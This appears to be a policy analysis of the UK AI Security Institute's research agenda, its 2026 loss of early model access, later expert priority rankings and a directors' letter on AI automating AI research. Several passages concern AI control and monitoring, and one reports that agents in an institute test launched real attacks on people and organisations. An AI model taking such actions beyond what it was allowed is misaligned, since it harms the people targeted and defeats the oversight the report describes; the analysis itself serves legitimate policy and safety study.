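The institute's access may already have been getting worse. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House's request may not explain both refusals.

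On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that British ministers were preparing to call for international rules and tougher security.

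The direct damage was probably small. The institute published results on GPT-6 Astra during the dispute, so its work on the most advanced models had not stopped entirely. But much of the value of early testing comes from letting a company fix problems before release. If the institute receives a model 17 days late and the company releases it on time, the institute may not find a problem until criminals have had a chance to exploit it.

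The institute could still test a model after its release, but it might have only the access of an ordinary customer. It has often relied on companies for greater access, for example to run its cyber tests without the developers' filters. With the filters on, it might underestimate what a model could do if the filters later failed.

Some of the work on the agenda would continue through a much longer interruption. The alignment team can prove theorems without an unreleased model, the societal resilience team mainly needs evidence about how people use AI, and researchers could still study open-weight models. The interruption would most harm the institute's ability to give early warnings about cyber-attacks, self-replication and weak safeguards, and those warnings are among the main reasons for having the institute inside government.

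A plan that relies on one organisation's special access to models can fail if the organisation loses that access, even when the plan's questions are good. An open-problem list is still useful to every other team that can get a suitable model. The institute had also planned for officials in Washington who wanted its results, but in September 2026 those officials tried to make it wait for their own results.

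### The argument over what the institute is for

Two weeks after access returned, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful AI agents, but thought its position was delicate as calls for regulation grew.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a stronger case for the institute's record. They call it "highly effective" and, citing its parent department's annual report, say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It has also attracted skilled people despite paying less than private companies. Other countries' safety institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free software for running tests on AI models.

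They object that this success depends on goodwill that the institute can no longer take for granted. The institute also faces competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Legislation could give it a right to test models, but ministers have been slow to legislate. When the institute opened applications for the systemic grants in 2024, its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* mentioned a government commitment to "highly targeted legislation" for the few companies making the most powerful models. Two years later, the institute still had no power to compel those companies to let it test their models.

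There is a reasonable argument for not making the institute a regulator. Companies may be more open with researchers who can't punish them, and they can voluntarily offer help that is hard to specify in a law, such as a conversation with the engineers who built a safeguard. If the institute became a regulator, companies might respond through lawyers and hand over only what the law required.

The argument for legal powers is that a company's goodwill is least reliable when it has something to hide. A power to inspect would be useful even if ministers seldom used it, because companies would then face consequences for refusing. The autumn dispute only partly supports this view. The pressure came from the White House, so a British law would have left the companies with a legal duty in Britain and a conflicting request from the US government. They might have obeyed the law, delayed their British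 releases or asked the two governments to settle the matter.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They propose, among other things, that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check whether other organisations' AI systems are safe and reliable. The industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and a 2025 government plan estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. The institute could develop Inspect into a common standard and help decide what companies must do to test AI for critical infrastructure. A separate accreditation service would then certify those companies.

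This would give the institute influence that Washington could not easily remove. It would also make the institute partly responsible for promoting an industry, which is a different job from finding out how dangerous a model is. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. Sharing software also carries a risk, because if every company tests models with Inspect, a flaw in it could affect all their results.

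They also want the institute to work with ARIA on neglected subjects such as verification, which the institute left out of its 2025 agenda. They argue that Britain would make a good honest broker because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower. Verification would suit an institute with uncertain access to unreleased models, since some of the work, such as checking a chip's location, does not require them.

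Their warning against "becoming a research funder" is harder to accept. They fear that funding research would stretch the institute's technical staff, and those staff did spend time helping shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project improve their proposals. But the institute has funded research since its first systemic grants. Its grants have supported work on jobs, privacy and decision theory that its own teams had no plans to do, and that work can continue even if the White House doesn't let the institute see the next model.

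## Mid-2025 to December 2026: later rankings and priority lists

While the institute was finishing its agenda, others were asking experts to rank many of the same problems. Their results came out from May 2025 onwards, too late to inform the agenda, but they are a useful check on it. If researchers who had never seen the agenda wanted funding for the same subjects, the institute's choices were probably not eccentric.

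### What 53 experts wanted funded

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to find out which technical research on AI reliability and security would do the most good for a fairly small sum. They listed 105 research areas, starting from the 2024 list by Anwar and colleagues, and asked 515 researchers to rate them. Most had written important papers in one of the areas. Only 53 took part, and each rated about ten areas. The last answers arrived on 4 March 2025, two months before the agenda came out.

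Respondents chose the subjects they knew about. For each area, they marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: another $10 million or so, spent over two years, would lead to significant, measurable progress.

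O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise":

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. These five areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Nearest part of the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How abilities emerge as models grow** | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | No area of its own; closest to science of evaluations |
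| **Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Dual-use science |
| **Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion** | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | Autonomous systems; human influence |
| **Oversight and monitoring of AI agents** | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | Control |
| **Tests of hacking ability** | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Cyber misuse |

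Four of the five match areas where the institute already had a team. The exception is the top one, predicting what larger models will be able to do. The institute has since measured how fast some abilities are improving, such as the length of hacking task a model can complete. That is an easier problem because it means extending a trend in something models can already do, whereas GPT-3's arithmetic had no trend to extend before a model had learned any.

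The order of the five areas means very little. Three people rated the importance of weapons tests. If one of them had rated it one point lower, the area's score would have been 18.78 and it would have fallen from second place to below the other four. The same change would have moved the top area down to third, but agent monitoring, which had nine ratings, would have kept its place.

Small numbers of ratings also affect which areas rank highest. An average of three ratings is more likely than an average of nine to be very high or very low by chance. The survey collected about five assessments per area, but four of the top five areas had only three or four ratings for each statement, so some of them may be there by luck. O'Brien and colleagues dropped areas with two ratings or fewer and asked readers to treat the results as "directional", and the data support little more than that.

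Another problem is that most respondents were rating their own fields, and people who have spent years on a problem usually think that it matters and that money would help. This makes it less informative that all but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more for both importance and tractability, which O'Brien and colleagues called a strong signal for funders.

For the same reason, the survey's discouraging results are more convincing than its encouraging ones. Respondents rated eight areas as very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. Some of these areas involved security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's weights, and the others involved understanding in depth how models work. If even specialists doubted that modest grants would quickly improve understanding of models, the institute had some reason to treat interpretability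 as a tool for narrower jobs. But it could also have drawn the opposite conclusion, because its budget reached £66 million a year and it could afford the larger and longer programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommended for such areas.

Multiplying the scores hides the trade-off between importance and tractability. An area that scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability gets 15, while an area that scores 4 for both gets 16. A funder with $10 million may well prefer the second area, but a government could reasonably prefer the first.

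Practical work generally did better than theory in the survey. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests of dangerous abilities, which supports the institute's heavy spending on tests. The alignment team's theorems about debate look less attractive by this standard, partly because the question about tractability favours work that shows results within two years. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues recommended tools for scalable oversight in the short term. They also recommended more research on how AI agents affect one another, which the institute had assigned to its societal resilience team.

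O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and "sociotechnical" questions, which concern how people and technology affect each other, from the survey. Its ratings therefore can't show whether the institute was right to leave out bias, rivalry between developers or the concentration of power.

### An international list and its revision

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) has a stronger claim to represent the whole field. It came out of a conference on 26 April 2025, ten days before the agenda was published. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell drafted it, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at the conference, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Chinese and American universities.

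It is not an independent check, though. Three of the contributors worked for the institute, and the committee said it had drawn on the institute's research priorities. It had also used the lists by Anthropic, Anwar and colleagues, and Reuel and colleagues. Because the two lists share so many people and sources, their agreement is unsurprising.

*The Singapore Consensus* divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after they are built. It uses "control" more broadly than the agenda does, in the engineering sense of monitoring any system's behaviour and correcting it, rather than only limiting a system that may be misaligned. In 2025 it also placed societal resilience under control, because preparing society for the effects of AI is a way of responding once systems are in use.

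The section on development begins with what a system is for. It distinguishes *verification*, which asks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which asks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. For example, a bus timetable can meet every target the council set and still be useless to residents. The agenda has very little on validation in this sense.

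The group also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that even competitors would gain from sharing. Its examples included risk management standards and some verification methods. It compared these areas with aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information although they compete. Sharing such research is a way to work around competition, but it does not establish how much competition makes companies cut corners.

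Singapore convened a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries, and the group revised its priorities. The biggest change was to make societal resilience a fourth main area. Misuse and accidents had become more common, and the group thought prevention would not be enough. The institute had given resilience its own team a year earlier, but that team mainly planned to measure the effects of AI, while the 2026 list also includes research on how to respond to incidents and repair weaknesses quickly.

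The revision gave much more space to AI agents and had a companion report on managing their risks. It also put new emphasis on models that anyone can download, models that can detect when they are being tested, and companies that use AI to supervise other AI. The institute's control, safeguards and autonomous systems teams had all planned related work in May 2025. In a guide for policymakers, the group added headings for child safety and harm to users' mental health. The agenda had mentioned child sexual abuse material as a subject the institute was exploring, and the institute's human influence team was already studying emotional dependence on chatbots.

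The international list moved closer to the agenda in some respects. This may be because the institute chose its priorities well, because its staff helped with both versions of the list, or because agents and misuse had become too prominent to ignore by 2026.

### Security against thieves and rival states

The institute put "security" in its name in 2025, but it uses the word very broadly. In July 2026 another group, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, published *AI Security Priorities*, which covers security in a narrower sense, mainly protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. They interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. More than 20 people contributed, and the final list has 18 priority areas.

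Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, this group kept importance and cost-effectiveness in separate rankings. The top six in each are very different:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A public collection of security tools and guidance |
| **2** | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-level red-teaming |
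| **3** | Rules for what AI agents may do and use | Plans for responding to incidents |
| **4** | Hardware that protects AI systems while they run | Risk management for AI agents |
| **5** | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI system might attack the computers that host it |
| **6** | Partnerships between governments and companies | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

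Only information sharing appears in both columns, though risk management for AI agents, which came tenth for importance, also did fairly well on both measures. A collection of tools would be a cheap way to start for someone with a small budget, but it would not replace a deterrence strategy. Readers can see this difference because the two measures were not combined into one score.

Much of this work falls outside what the institute counts as research. Scientists could help design secure hardware, but they can't decide how Britain should respond if another state steals a model. The closest match with the institute's 2025 plans is the study of AI systems that attack their own hosts. In the month Gekker and colleagues published their list, agents in one of the institute's own tests began acting against real people and organisations, which made the subject less hypothetical.

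Some of the authors had a financial interest in the results. Three worked for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI developers and governments, and two of the three had founded it and owned shares. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for expert red-teaming, which came second for cost-effectiveness, could bring the company more business. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents.

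The authors disclosed all this, and RAND, the American research organisation where several of them worked, had independent reviewers look for bias. The reviewers could check whether the recommendations followed from the evidence, but not how a different company would have run the workshop. The ranking of red-teaming therefore deserves some caution, while the top ranking of deterrence is easier to trust because Irregular does not sell it.

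### From questions to working practices

The institute's 2025 agenda described what its researchers wanted to find out. Its post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, describes technical practices and controls that the institute thinks AI developers most urgently need. Three weeks earlier, in a speech to the United Nations, the Prime Minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

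The institute said it made the change because AI had improved so fast in recent months that several existing ways of managing its risks had fallen behind. It also said risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. Testing a model before release is a good way to protect the public from a dangerous product, but it comes too late if the model has already caused harm inside the company that made it.

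AISI's own agents launched attacks during a test in July, and on 23 October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the most serious one.

The change from research to practice is smaller than it looks, because the agenda already listed shared standards as a route to impact and the control team had planned to study whether companies' measures were strong enough. In 2026 the institute was ready to recommend some measures.

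AISI wrote in the post that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped that good practice could later become formal technical standards. It said it would work on this with industry and other public bodies, including its American counterpart. The post came out a day after the Telegraph reported that the White House had given up its attempt to delay the institute's access to new models, so it was a bad time to start a dispute with American companies.

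The following month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Their list of ten gaps in British policy included the lack of a legal right to examine models. It also included controls on how companies train models and use them internally, the power to stop a dangerous activity, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The institute and the MPs agreed that risks begin before a model's release. They differed over whether developers should be free to ignore advice about those risks, or at least the institute was in no position to argue against that freedom.

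The international network that published guidance on evaluation in July had also discussed open questions about testing AI agents, according to AISI. The network began in 2024 as a group of "AI Safety Institutes" and now describes itself as a network for measurement, evaluation and science. Like AISI, it dropped "safety" from its name but kept working on much the same problems.

### A letter about AI that builds AI

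On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day. The letter warned about current risks rather than setting out a research plan, but it shows which problems the institute now considered most urgent.

The directors wrote that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that no reliable evidence showed that today's safety and security techniques could keep more capable systems safe. They also wrote that current methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

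This was a blunt thing for civil servants to tell a prime minister, but the institute's alignment researchers had come to much the same view in 2025. The letter also leaves room for hope, because a lack of evidence that a method will work on future systems is not evidence that it will fail. But without evidence that the method will work, anyone who says a much more capable system will be safe is guessing to some extent.

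What had changed since 2025 was how much AI companies relied on AI to do their research. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, lists figures that the directors had collected:

- OpenAI reported that its researchers each directed an average of nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves. At the start of the year the figure had been half a day.
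- OpenAI's agents completed almost half of research tasks lasting several hours without human help.
- Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- METR estimated from internal company data that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

These numbers measure different things, and the largest is not the most important. If six days of agent work were worth as much as six days of a researcher's time, each researcher would be getting seven days' work done in one, but METR estimates that progress has only doubled in speed. Much of the agents' work may be less useful than a person's, or the companies may be short of something agents can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. Doubling the speed would still be a very large effect, because it would fit two years of improvements into one and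 halve the time available to find out whether each new model was safe.

The companies' own figures also depend on definitions, such as what Anthropic counts as AI "leading" a piece of research. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. That figure measures how heavily OpenAI used its agents, but not how much they discovered.

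People struggle to keep up with the amount of work AI agents do. About 30,000 agents run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. If one person could properly follow ten agents, which is probably optimistic, the company would need 3,000 people watching at any given moment. In practice, AI systems have to do much of the watching, and people need a reason to trust those systems.

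This was close to the situation Buhl and colleagues had imagined in their 2025 safety case, except that the companies had reached large-scale automated research without the mathematical guarantee that the argument relied on. The alignment team had chosen a relevant problem, but it arose before anyone had solved it.

The agenda of 2025 had no separate area for AI that improves AI, although several teams worked on parts of it. In November 2026 it was at the centre of British policy. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Burnham would chair a cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He wanted countries to agree on four things:

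1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and is out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget had set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

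### Omitted questions that returned

Of the omitted questions, verification reappears most clearly in the later lists. The MPs listed independent verification of safety claims among their ten gaps. Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh for importance, and Burnham's third point depends on outsiders being able to check what developers tell them.

However, nearly all the new interest was in checking companies. An auditor who visits a developer with its consent can ask for documents, interview staff and run tests. It is much harder to find out whether a foreign government is secretly training a model it has promised not to train. Reuel and colleagues' ideas for locating chips were partly about this harder problem, which appears in neither the four points nor the MPs' list of gaps. This problem will need work if countries sign a Manchester Compact.

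The question of what AI systems should value also returned in a more modest form. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) gave advice on writing model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, and identified eight open problems in writing them. Developers writing a specification must decide such things as when a model should refuse a request, which gives practical answers to some abstract questions about values but doesn't settle who should have the right to decide.

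Bias, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners and the welfare of AI systems, which the institute's agenda also omitted, were not among the top-ranked areas in the expert survey or the security list. This gives the institute's choices only a little support, because the survey had excluded social questions and the security experts had a different task. Rivalry between developers came up mostly as an obstacle to sharing information. Burnham said that elected governments should shape the future of AI, which touches on the concentration of power, but his four points would apply equally well however many companies controlled the technology.

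The most direct proposal to fill a gap came on 17 November, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that the institute write a new research agenda with ARIA. It would cover AI verification and what they called "agentic trust infrastructure", meaning ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. People in the industry had already called for a large British investment in verification. The institute would help set the priorities and lend its technical staff.

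The proposal suits both organisations, because ARIA already funds AI safety research on a large scale and the institute knows more about what the newest models can do. Working through ARIA would also respect Cavanaugh and Camilleri's warning that the institute should not become a research funder. They were writing in a personal capacity, though, and the government did not take up the idea in its announcements of 30 November.

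They also asked for an agenda on "one or more" of the subjects, which allowed the institute to avoid the harder ones. Tracing agents is the more comfortable choice because it would have helped with the incident in July, companies would probably welcome it, and it raises no awkward questions about inspecting other countries. It would help investigators identify whose agent had attacked a hospital, but it would not help Britain check whether another government was keeping its promises.
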